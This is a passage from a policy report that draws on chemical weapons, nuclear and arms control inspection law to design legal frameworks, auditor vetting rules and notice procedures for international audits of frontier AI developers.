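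The government then asks for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". A facility agreement cannot remove this right. If the owner refuses, the government asks a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present. For a routine inspection, the government does not need to suspect the company of anything. The judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant once an official swears to a list of facts, including that the convention is in force, that the site is subject to routine inspection, and that the OPCW chose it by the agreed procedure. For most industrial sites, the official must also swear that the site has not had more than one routine inspection that year. For the less dangerous chemicals, the inspection must not bring the national total above 20.

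A challenge inspection is harder to carry out if the owner refuses, because the government then needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Another state requests a challenge inspection to investigate a suspicion, and its evidence may be thin or may come from intelligence that it won't share with an American court. A judge applying American law correctly could then deny the warrant, which would put the United States in breach of the convention.

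An AI statute could narrow this gap by making it a crime not to declare a large computing cluster. Satellite pictures of an undeclared data centre and its electricity supply might then be enough for a warrant, even if nobody outside knew what the machines were training.

Inspections in the United States under the Chemical Weapons Convention may not extend to financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data unless the convention requires it. Research data is of minor importance when inspecting a chemical plant, but at an AI developer it includes the training logs and test results that auditors need. If a country copied this exclusion for AI audits, the international agreement would have to name those records as open to audit, or auditors could be denied access to them.

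The other provision bars staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from the visits and requires an FBI agent on each one. Excluding other regulators gives a company less reason to fear that admitting the OPCW will lead to a fine for something unrelated. AI developers face copyright suits, privacy complaints and competition inquiries, so they would want the same assurance. The FBI agent is harder to justify in an AI audit, because employees might talk less freely in front of one.

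### The president's refusal and the ban on exporting samples

The two most disputed clauses of the 1998 law restrict inspections in the United States. The first lets the president refuse a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The second prohibits sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

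The refusal power is open to objection because the convention contains no such right. The convention forbids reservations to its articles, and it lets an inspected state restrict what inspectors see but not turn them away. The OPCW's Executive Council can already stop a challenge inspection it finds frivolous or abusive, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. A state with something to hide could also adopt the same clause and cite the American one as precedent.

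Defenders can answer that the clause was one of the concessions needed for the United States to join. The Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions, and many senators feared for defence sites and company secrets. The clause also changes only domestic law, so a president who used it would still break the convention and have to answer to the other parties. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the power's worst effects remained theoretical.

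That record offers little reassurance about AI, because national security was a plausible ground for refusal at only a few chemical plants, while frontier developers sell to armed forces and their models can find weaknesses in computer networks. A president could truthfully say that inspecting almost any frontier developer "may" pose a threat. An AI law would do better to let the president postpone or limit a visit rather than refuse it, and to require that the inspectorate be given written reasons and offered another way to answer its question.

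The ban on exporting samples, which the Senate made one of its conditions, is easier to defend. A sample can reveal how a company makes a product, inspectors can analyse samples on site with their own equipment, and the United States has laboratories that the OPCW has designated for the work. But the convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves a site, so that nobody has to rely on a single result. If both laboratories are American, the other parties have to trust the country under inspection.

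AI auditors take copies of files where other inspectors take samples. The statute should treat copies of model weights differently from copies of logs and test results. A ban on taking weights abroad would be sensible, because the weights are the product and anyone who has them can run the model. But applying the same ban to every log and test result would stop the inspectorate from asking a second group of experts to check a finding at headquarters.

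### Authorisation by a minister in Britain

In Britain, a minister, not a judge, authorises chemical weapons inspections. Under section 25 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the minister signs an authorisation that describes the area, states the type of inspection and names the inspectors. The authorisation gives the team the rights of access set out in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also allows an escort to accompany the team, and police officers to use reasonable force if the escort asks for help. The occupier can demand to see a copy but cannot challenge the inspection in court until it is over.

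Parliament had already used this method in the *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991*, which let in inspectors under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, so British drafters could adapt that Act's formula to AI. The method is fast, so a developer cannot hold off inspectors with a weekend of litigation while it deletes files. However, a company with a good objection, for example that the authorisation covers the wrong building, also has to wait. The minister can correct such a mistake by varying the area during the inspection.

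The British inspection clauses contain no equivalent of the president's power to refuse an inspection and no ban on samples leaving the country. They make samples held by inspectors inviolable. The minister "may" issue an authorisation, and so can presumably decline to, but no clause expressly allows a minister to keep inspectors out.

Section 36 may be the most useful part for AI. It lets the minister change the statute by order when the parties amend the convention, though most changes require a vote in each House. If the parties to an AI agreement revised its definition of a frontier model every year, a country with such a clause could keep its law up to date without passing a new act each time.

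Warrants take longer, but a developer that has lost before a judge has little left to argue when officials arrive, whereas a British company may feel that nobody independent has heard its case. An American host body would need a judge on call and a draft affidavit for each declared site.

### AI law measured against the list

Three sets of rules now give someone a right to check an AI developer: the EU AI Act, China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, and Illinois SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, and the Chinese measures have been in force since August 2023. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its audit duty begins a year later.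 The table compares their main provisions on checking developers.

| Power | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Developers notify the Commission of models above a computing threshold | Large developers file a yearly disclosure statement | Providers of influential public services file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment |
| Entry to premises | None in Articles 91 and 92 | None for officials; the developer may make its auditor work on site | A general duty to cooperate with official inspections |
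| Documents | The Commission can demand them | The auditor sees unredacted material | Providers explain training data and algorithms on request |
| Interviews | No express power | No express power | No express power |
| Preservation | No order against deletion | Audit reports and redacted information only | No order against deletion |
| Foreign auditors | Only if the Commission appoints them | Only if the developer hires them | None |
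| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of service |

The EU comes closest to having a law that could support an international audit. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers, including for withholding access.

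Under Article 92 the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. They must have technical expertise and be independent of AI developers, but the criteria do not include nationality, so the Commission could appoint an inspectorate's staff. The staff would then work for the Commission, which would decide what they examined and receive their results. Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if an agreement with them protects it. An EU host body could therefore share a good deal of information with foreign auditors, but under these articles it could not take them into a developer's building.

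Illinois relies on private auditors. From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, a vendor's summary, penalties are up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

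A foreign inspectorate could not use this law to demand anything, because the developer chooses the auditor. A developer that hired a foreign firm could require it to read documents on site and take no notes, on grounds that include American national security. State officials may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments or international bodies. A developer may, however, meet the Illinois requirements, including those on audits, by complying with a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. A federal law to carry out an AI agreement could be written to qualify, so that one set of audits would satisfy both.

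The bills in Congress and California follow the private model too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced in a text dated 22 July, would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations". These would assess developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would only have to hire an auditor each year. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. Before granting a licence, the department must make findings about the applicant's independence and methods, so an international inspectorate could in theory apply. Its licence would then depend on the government whose promises it was checking. The bill lapses when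 this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither proposal gave foreign auditors a right of access. Any bill that the legislature had not passed by the end of August 2026 lapsed with its two-year session. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, still treats SB 53, a transparency law, as California's main framework and finds that the state needs a stronger evaluation system. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 does not require annual independent audits.

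China's measures let officials require a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. The measures cover services offered to the public in China and exclude research and development that has not reached the public, so they do not apply to unreleased frontier models, which would interest auditors most. Officials must keep the company secrets they learn confidential and may not unlawfully pass them to others, so a new law would have to allow auditors working under an agreement to receive them.

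### Export rules on what auditors see

A developer can break export law without sending anything abroad. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and letting the person look at it can count as a release. If a Chinese auditor in San Francisco reads controlled code on a screen, that counts as an export to China. Showing the code to a team of six nationalities means six exports, and there may be more when the auditors discuss what they saw with colleagues at headquarters. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious employee would refuse to show the code.

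How much controlled technology an audit would release depends on US export controls at the time, which change quickly. The US already controls technology for designing and making advanced chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended control to the weights of the most advanced closed models, then announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In 2026 it banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5. The rules could change after a developer has prepared for an audit but before the auditors arrive. China's Export Control Law of 2020 likewise covers the supply of controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals, so American auditors would face the same obstacle there.

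Ordinary export licences are too slow, since American agencies have up to 90 days to decide an application. A better solution is a standing exception for auditors whom the host state has accepted, limited to the sites and subjects of the audit. American export rules already have an exception for items that IAEA and OPCW inspectors need for official work. An exception for AI audits would have to cover knowledge as well as equipment, and state that a developer who follows an escort's instructions commits no offence. Security officials would have to raise any objection to an auditor before the host state accepts that person, while there is still time to send someone else.

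### Secrecy law and the Chinese audit firms

Secrecy laws go further than export rules because they can forbid a company from handing over its own records even when it wants to. The United States and China argued for more than a decade over such restrictions in financial audits.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the PCAOB to inspect every accounting firm that audits companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms. About 200 Chinese companies had American listings, and their auditors' working papers were in China. Under Chinese rules from 2009, the papers had to stay in the country and Chinese regulators were expected to lead any inspection. A securities law in force since March 2020 forbids anyone to give documents about securities business to parties abroad without official approval. Chinese audit firms therefore could not comply with both countries' rules, and they followed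 China's.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the securities regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. A year later the board determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In August 2022 the board and Chinese authorities signed a protocol, and more than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. That access was enough for the board to find serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, which it reported the next May.

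The two governments emphasised different parts of the protocol. The PCAOB said that it alone chose which firms and audits to inspect, and that it could question staff directly. The China Securities Regulatory Commission said that Chinese regulators would pass documents to the Americans and take part in the interviews. Both descriptions can be true, because the inspectors could decide what to examine and ask while the Chinese regulators arranged their access to documents and staff. A host body would work in the same way.

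China's secrecy law forbade disclosure without approval, and the regulator gave its approval, so China did not have to repeal the law first. An AI statute can work the same way by naming the host body as the office that approves disclosure to accepted auditors and by setting a deadline for its decision. Without a deadline, the host body can block disclosure permanently by never deciding.

The case gives less reason to think that pressure would work on AI developers. China gave way when its companies stood to lose access to American investors, and no American AI developer faces a comparable threat. Some companies also avoided the problem by leaving. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York. An AI developer would find it harder to escape an agreement that covers its own country, but it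 could move sensitive work to a country outside the agreement.

### Immunity, confidentiality and compensation

Auditors must be free to leave the host country even if they find something embarrassing. Under the British law, inspectors have much of the protection diplomats have. Police may not arrest them, courts have no criminal and little civil jurisdiction over them, and their papers and approved equipment are inviolable. The equipment also enters free of customs duty. The protection covers inspection visits, including transit, but the convention allows an inspector's immunity from prosecution or suit to be waived. AI auditors would need the same protection for their laptops and notes, which customs officers in many countries can otherwise search.

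If an auditor with immunity leaks a company's secrets, the company may have nobody to sue. Confidentiality law partly addresses this. An American official who knowingly discloses protected business information faces up to five years in prison. The same section of the U.S. Code covers the OPCW's employees, though a prosecutor would first have to overcome their immunity. The maximum in Britain is two years. The U.S. Code also exempts the information from freedom of information requests, so competitors cannot obtain it that way.

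The American law also offers compensation. Under the U.S. Code, a company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the United States, which may not plead sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice before filing a property claim in the federal claims court, and during that year the State Department pursues diplomatic and other remedies. If the company then presents a plausible case that an inspector took or disclosed its information without authorisation, the government has to disprove the claim. The government tries to recover what it pays, and the inspector responsible faces at least ten years of sanctions. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, unless the president waives them.

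This arrangement puts the risk on the state that made the agreement, which seems fair, since the company did not choose to admit the inspectors. Compensation could be much larger in AI. A training method may be worth billions of dollars, and rivals often arrive at similar methods within months, through published research or by hiring each other's staff. The court has to consider whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection, but in AI that could happen with or without a leak. Because the government bears the burden of proof, taxpayers might pay for ideas that nobody stole. A signed record of exactly what each auditor saw would help both sides, as would a sealed description of the developer's main secrets, filed before the visit.

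British law is less generous to companies. Its inspection sections allow the minister to reimburse expenses but give companies no special claim for leaked secrets. Companies have to rely mainly on the criminal penalty, which does not compensate them for a leak.

The American law also requires the president to report to Congress every year on the cost of inspections to companies, the number of inspectors barred, any suspected espionage and any claims of lost trade secrets. An AI host body should publish a similar report to show whether fears of spying had come true and whether the office was turning auditors away too often.

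### Constitutional and sovereignty objections

The strongest constitutional objection in the United States comes from the Fourth Amendment, which protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when an employer refuses entry, but that they can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. The administrative warrant of 1998 fits that ruling. The court has allowed inspections without warrants in a few closely regulated trades, such as firearms and mining. In 2015 it counted only four such trades and declined to add hotels, so an AI law that allowed inspections without warrants would probably fail.

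Congress could try to avoid the constitutional question by making consent to audits a condition of federal contracts, which most frontier developers want. The 1998 law rules this out for chemical inspections by barring the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right in exchange for a contract or benefit. A new statute could leave out this ban, but courts would still limit what the government may demand in exchange for a contract.

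The Fifth Amendment protects employees from having to incriminate themselves but does not protect the company, so an auditor can insist on the company's records even when an engineer declines to speak. The amendment also requires compensation when the government takes property. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the right to sue in the 1998 law is partly a constitutional requirement.

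Some lawyers have also argued that foreign inspectors exercise government power without the appointment that the US Constitution requires of federal officers. Having a host body resolves most of this objection, because an American official obtains the warrant and carries it out, while the inspectors observe, ask questions and report. The inspectors cannot force entry, seize servers or impose fines. An AI agreement that let foreign auditors order a developer to stop training would be much harder to defend.

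The same division of labour answers part of the objection that audits infringe sovereignty, because a state that ratifies an agreement has consented to the visits and its own officials give the auditors access. But the burden would still be unequal. Under a global agreement, the United States and China would receive almost all the audits, while the other members would send auditors and receive few or none. The American limit of 20 inspections a year at some kinds of chemical site was one way to make such a burden predictable. An AI agreement could set a similar limit for routine audits and exempt challenge inspections.

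## Accepting the auditors and answering the notice

Even where national law gives foreign auditors a right of entry, the host state will want to know who they are. It therefore accepts or rejects proposed auditors long before any visit, and an inspection notice can name only those it has accepted. Arms control agreements already work this way, though they differ in how easily a state can reject someone.

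### How states accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* give the fullest version of the procedure. The OPCW's secretariat sends each member state the names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience of the inspectors it proposes. The state must acknowledge the list immediately. It then has 30 days to reject any of them in writing, with or without a reason, and anyone not rejected by then counts as accepted. Within the same 30 days, it must issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years, so that no inspector has to apply for one after a notice has gone out.

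A state can later object to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the secretariat receives it. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone named in the team. Otherwise a government could wait to see which experts were coming and reject the best of them.

The 30 days in the silence rule start only when the state acknowledges the list, so a government can delay them indefinitely by not acknowledging it. An AI agreement could close this gap by starting the count when the inspectorate sends the list, over a channel that records delivery.

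Nuclear safeguards began with a rule more favourable to the host. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the agency needs the state's consent to each inspector. The state should reply within 30 days, but the agency may appoint only people the state has accepted, so a state can keep an inspector out by not replying. The state can also object to an accepted inspector at any time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors. The Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, reversed the effect of not replying. Where the protocol is in force, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state rejects them within three months.

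New START made it hardest to remove an inspector after accepting one. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host could do so only if it found that the person was under indictment in its territory, had a criminal conviction, had been expelled by the host, or had broken the rules of inspection. It could remove aircrew members just by deciding they were unacceptable. The host still had some discretion over removing inspectors, since a government decides for itself whom to expel.

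An AI agreement could combine the convention's rule on silence with New START's list of grounds for objection. The host would have a month to object to a newly proposed auditor for any reason. After that, it could object only for a reason that the inspectorate could check.

### Iran's withdrawal of consent in 2023

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said they made up about a third of the core group assigned to Iran and included experts with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. The United States and European governments had criticised Iran at the agency's board a few days earlier, and the inspectors were reportedly French and German. Grossi called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

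Iran kept admitting other inspectors, so it could say that inspections continued. The agency could propose replacements, but they would not know the plants as well. The Board of Governors offered no quick remedy because it was already in dispute with Iran over many other issues. By November 2024, fourteen months later, Iran had agreed only to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors.

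Under the chemical weapons rules, Iran's objections would still have taken effect, but only after 30 days. If too few inspectors remained, the OPCW's director general could have asked the Executive Council to step in. Under New START's rules, Iran would have needed grounds for removing each person.

States have good reasons for wanting a right to object. American newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A government that suspects an auditor of spying can't always prove it without exposing its own sources. But an unlimited right would do more damage in AI than in most fields, because so few people have the skills to audit it. Suppose an inspectorate proposes 60 auditors, nine of whom can read the code that trains a model. A host that rejects six of those nine has turned away only 10% of the list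 but two thirds of the specialists. The remaining three could hardly cover two audits at once.

The agreement should therefore set a minimum number of accepted auditors for each skill as well as for the whole list. If an objection would take either number below its minimum, the auditor would stay on the list until the host had accepted a replacement with the same skill. The host would need an exception for emergencies. If it had evidence that an auditor had stolen files, for example, it could suspend that person at once and give its reasons in confidence to the head of the inspectorate. The host body should publish how many auditors it rejects for each skill, because a total for the whole list would hide the pattern in the example.

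### Employment, shares, nationality and clearance

The chemical weapons rules contain little about inspectors' private interests. They forbid inspectors to do paid outside work in the country they are inspecting and call for a description of their professional experience. That may be enough for chemists on long contracts with an international organisation, but many AI auditors will have worked for a developer, and they may hope to work for one again or own part of one.

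Each proposed auditor should declare their employers over the past five years, any consultancies and any job offers. A former employee of the audited developer might favour old colleagues or hold a grudge, and a former employee of its closest rival would know which secrets were worth taking. These people should stay on the list, because rejecting them all would leave hardly anyone qualified. But they should be barred for two years from audits of a former employer, as the host body's own officials are, and also from audits of its direct competitors. The inspectorate would apply this rule when it chose a team, and the host body would check the result when the notice arrived.

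An auditor can sell stock in a listed company within a day, but people who have left a private developer often hold shares that they cannot freely sell. Auditors with such shares should not work on any audit that could noticeably change their value, which may rule out audits of competitors too. Holding a broad index fund should not disqualify anyone, since almost every pension contains some Microsoft or Alphabet stock.

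Arms control treaties set opposite precedents on inspectors' nationality. Under New START, inspectors worked for the rival government, and both sides accepted that as the purpose of the arrangement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* excludes nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state. If the United States requested an inspection in China, that rule would exclude all American and Chinese experts, who probably make up a large share of the people able to do the work. A global AI inspectorate might keep the rule for challenge inspections, where findings are most likely to be disputed, and let nationals of any state join routine audits.

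An auditor's nationality also affects whether a developer may show them export-controlled code, so the host body should settle any export question while it is considering whether to accept them.

A host state will rarely be able to give a foreign auditor a full security clearance, because investigations take months and depend on records that another government may refuse to share. Within 30 days, the host can check a name against its criminal and intelligence files and ask the inspectorate what vetting it has done. A person who passes can see commercial secrets under the agreement, but not classified material. The acceptance list should state the limits on what each auditor may see, so that everyone knows them before the audit begins.

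Developers will also have opinions about the proposed auditors. A company may know that one of them left it after a bitter dispute, or is suing it. The host body could give developers a week to comment in confidence, but it should not give them a veto, because a company under suspicion would have a strong reason to use one.

### What the notice contains

An inspection notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the type of inspection, the site, the inspectors' names, the point of entry, and the date, time and means of arrival. If the team is coming on a special flight, the notice also covers clearance for the aircraft. An IAEA notice is shorter. It names the inspectors, the facilities and the period of the visit, and adds the place and time of arrival if the inspectors are coming from abroad.

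For a challenge inspection, the OPCW's *Notification Formats in Challenge Inspection* (1997) provides a form for each message. The host receives the original request, including the concern behind it, and a description of the site's location. The forms also have space for passport numbers and an equipment list, which help border authorities let the team through quickly.

AI auditors would need to add to the notice the developer's legal name, the systems they want to examine and the period they want records from. Without the systems and the period, the host body cannot tell the developer which records to preserve, and has to freeze either too little or almost everything. The notice also has to cover records the developer keeps elsewhere, such as with a cloud provider.

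Putting the auditors' exact questions in the notice would be unwise. A developer that knew the audit concerned one failed safety test could spend the notice period preparing its staff to explain that test. In a challenge inspection under the convention, the inspection team tells the host its mandate only on arrival at the point of entry. AI auditors could likewise hand over their exact questions when they arrive, and the notice could list only broad categories of records, such as all safety tests from a given quarter.

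### Checking that the notice is genuine

Anyone who could forge a notice might get into a developer's most secure rooms. The OPCW's common understandings, adopted with the forms in 1997, call for each state and the organisation to agree on a means of transmission that ensures the validity of a request. Messages carry a classification, a reference code and the time in GMT. Using GMT prevents confusion over deadlines in a country with several time zones, since 09:00 in Washington is 06:00 in San Francisco.

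An AI host body would need stronger proof, because software can now imitate a familiar voice or writing style. The inspectorate could sign each notice digitally with a secret key that only it holds, and the host could check the signature with a matching public key. Officials should exchange the public keys in person. After checking the signature, the duty officer would call the inspectorate on a number already on file, never one given in the message, and ask whoever answers to confirm the reference code.

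The developer needs protection against impostors too. It should admit auditors only if the host body has confirmed the visit and the auditors are with an escort the developer can identify.

If the signature fails verification or nobody answers at the inspectorate, the duty officer should still have the developer's records preserved for a day, because the auditors could lose their evidence if a genuine notice were ignored. If the notice turns out to be forged, the company will only have stored some extra data. Nobody should enter the building until the check has succeeded.

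### What an acknowledgement concedes

The convention gives a state one hour to acknowledge a notice. Lawyers don't have time to examine the request in that hour, and they don't need to, because the OPCW's form for a challenge inspection asks the host to confirm only that it received the notice at a stated time. Acknowledging receipt does not mean that the host accepts the suspicion as justified, agrees to the boundary of the site, or agrees to every question the inspectors may ask.

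The host can still raise those points. In a challenge inspection, it can propose a different boundary and protect sensitive objects unrelated to chemical weapons. In any inspection, it can turn away equipment that does not match the approved description and object to questions it considers irrelevant. But it can no longer remove members of the team once the OPCW has notified it, whether or not it has replied. After acknowledging the notice, it also cannot plausibly claim that the notice never arrived.

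A host body should reply with fixed wording that the duty officer can send without asking anyone. If an official adds a sentence about the merits, even a friendly one, it may be quoted later in a dispute. The head of the office should send any objection in a separate message.

### Always-open message desks

The duty post needs staff around the clock to meet a one-hour deadline. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, built to send and receive messages at any hour, show how such a desk can work for decades between governments that distrust each other. An officer at one centre sends a notice in an agreed format over a dedicated link. The officer at the other confirms receipt, has the notice translated and passes it to the ministries that must act on it.

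The officers don't negotiate or decide whether a notice is justified, so they can answer quickly even when relations are bad. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 messages under New START in its first twelve years, an average of about six a day. Most reported routine events such as the movement of missiles. These routine messages kept the link working and the staff in practice for the rarer inspection notices. In 2013 the two governments extended the system beyond missiles by agreeing to use the centres for warnings about cyber incidents.

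The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could also carry audit notices. Both ends would need staff on duty at night and agreed message formats. They would also need to exchange routine messages regularly, because a link used only for accusations would sit unused for months and nobody could be sure it worked.

A message desk can't make a government admit inspectors, however. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022, arguing that Western visa and flight restrictions kept its own inspectors from travelling. That may not have been its real motive. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*, the United States determined in January 2023 that Russia was in breach of the treaty, and President Putin announced a suspension three weeks later. Long-lasting visas and standing flight clearances, which the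 treaty's annex also required, remove some excuses for halting inspections, but only if no other law cancels the visas or clearances.

### How much time the host gets

Agreements count the host's time from different starting points. The table uses the shortest notice that each set of rules normally allows.

| Inspection | Notice and acknowledgement | Time from arrival to access |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visit to a general chemical plant | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant; host acknowledges within 1 hour | Host helps the team reach the site within 12 hours of entering the country; briefing of up to 3 hours |
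| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team enters the country; host acknowledges within 1 hour | Team reaches the site's boundary within 36 hours, or 24 for a declared site; access within 108 hours at the latest |
| IAEA, routine inspection | 24 hours for plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; one week elsewhere; some visits unannounced | Notice runs to arrival at the facility itself |
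| IAEA, complementary access | 24 hours; 2 hours or less for other buildings at a site that inspectors are already visiting | Notice runs to arrival at the location itself |
| New START | 32 hours before the team enters the country, without naming the site | Team names the site within 4 hours; host takes it there within 24 hours of that |

The 120-hour figure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, which covers plants that make ordinary chemicals. Complementary access is the wider access that the Additional Protocol added. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) describes the purpose of complementary access as checking that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or resolving questions about what it has declared.

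A challenge inspection comes with 12 hours' notice, and the host may take another 108 hours after the team arrives before giving access, for a total of 120 hours, or five days. Up to 72 of those hours are for negotiating at the site over where its boundary runs. An AI agreement could lead to a similar dispute over which computer systems an audit covers, unless the parties settled this in advance for each important developer.

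New START gave the host more warning but less information. Russian officials knew that American inspectors were coming, but they might not learn which base the team would inspect until four hours after it had landed. Withholding the developer's name would help less in AI audits, because a country may have only a handful of frontier developers, and each could prepare whenever a notice arrived. The inspectorate could still usefully withhold which of a developer's offices or data centres it planned to visit.

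The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require access to a suspected site within 24 hours, which is faster than most of these. The IAEA already works to that deadline at some facilities, but its inspectors usually visit plants whose layout and records they know. An AI host would have to meet the same deadline at a company that might never have been audited.

The United States has some experience with notice this short. Under its regulations for complementary access, as reproduced by LegalFix, the IAEA notifies the government at least 24 hours before its team reaches a location. The Commerce Department then informs the owner in writing as soon as possible. An advance team can help the owner, free of charge, to prepare and to identify controlled technology or national security information. According to Counsel Stack, the underlying statute allows notices to be posted at the site,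 as the chemical weapons law does.

### A notice at 09:00 with access due in 24 hours

Suppose an AI agreement allowed an hour to acknowledge a notice and 24 hours to provide access. A notice arrives at 09:00, naming six auditors who will land that evening and want to see a developer's safety tests from the previous six months. The developer is two hours' drive from the host body, in the same time zone.

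| Time | Who acts | What they do | What they log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Duty officer | Opens the notice, checks its signature, telephones the inspectorate and alerts colleagues | Time of receipt in GMT, reference code, name of the person who confirmed |
| 09:15 | Head of the office | Signs a preservation order that the legal officer drafted in advance | Time of signature; systems and dates covered |
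| 09:20 | Duty officer | Sends the order to the developer's counterpart and its cloud provider | Time at which each received it |
| 09:35 | Developer's counterpart | Stops automatic deletion and confirms this in writing | Each system, the time deletion stopped, any exception |
| 09:45 | Duty officer | Acknowledges the notice | Copy of the message and proof of delivery |
| 10:30 | Security officer | Checks the six names against the acceptance list and sends the equipment list to customs | Any name or item that does not match |
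| 11:00 | Legal officer | Gives the developer formal notice and asks for consent; applies for a warrant if it refuses | The developer's answer and the time |
| 14:00 | Lead escort | Reaches the site and arranges rooms, badges and staff for interviews | What is ready and what is missing |
| 16:00 | Technical lead | Tests whether old log files are still there | Files checked and results |
| 20:00 | Lead escort and security officer | Meet the auditors at the airport and check their equipment | Time of arrival; items admitted or excluded |
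| 07:30 | Lead escort | Brings the auditors to the site for a one-hour briefing | Times at which the briefing starts and ends |
| 09:00 | Developer's counterpart | Opens the agreed rooms and systems | Time of access, signed by the lead escort and the auditors' team leader |

The schedule has some slack in the afternoon and overnight. If the developer refuses consent at 11:00, the legal officer has 22 hours to obtain a warrant. If the auditors' flight is three hours late, they get less sleep but still get access. The first hour is much tighter because three people, or their deputies, have to act one after another.

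The log matters most when something goes wrong. If the auditors got access at noon instead of 09:00, the inspectorate would want to know whether the developer, the host body or the airline caused the delay. Entries made at the time are much better evidence than officials' memories a month later. The host body should therefore let the auditors' team leader see the log on arrival and add corrections.

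### Why short notice protects digital evidence less well

Short notice works in chemical inspections partly because the evidence is hard to remove. Traces of a banned chemical can remain in soil, in waste water and on equipment surfaces, and the convention lets challenge inspectors sample all three. Anyone moving tanks or drums has to drive them out through a gate.

A developer can send digital evidence abroad over a network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second can move in about 27 minutes. In the example above, the developer stops its automatic deletion 35 minutes after the notice arrives, and by then the model could already have reached another country. Over the full 24 hours, the same connection could carry about 108 terabytes, and large data centres have much faster connections. Deleting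 a file can take far less time than copying it, and if the file is encrypted, destroying the key makes it unreadable.

The convention's rules for monitoring exits would not help much either. In a challenge inspection, the host has up to 12 hours after the inspectors enter the country to start recording the vehicles that leave the site. With the minimum notice of 12 hours before they arrive, vehicles could leave unrecorded for 24 hours. Even after recording starts, inspectors may not search people who leave or their private cars, so an employee could carry out a terabyte of data in a coat pocket.

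Shortening the notice to an hour would not solve this, because the transfer takes less than half an hour. The IAEA carries out some routine inspections without notice, but even an unannounced auditor has to pass reception, find an escort and reach a computer. Permanent access would remove the delay at places such as data centres, where Scher and colleagues propose initially keeping inspectors beside the chips, but it would still not let inspectors see everything on a developer's office computers.

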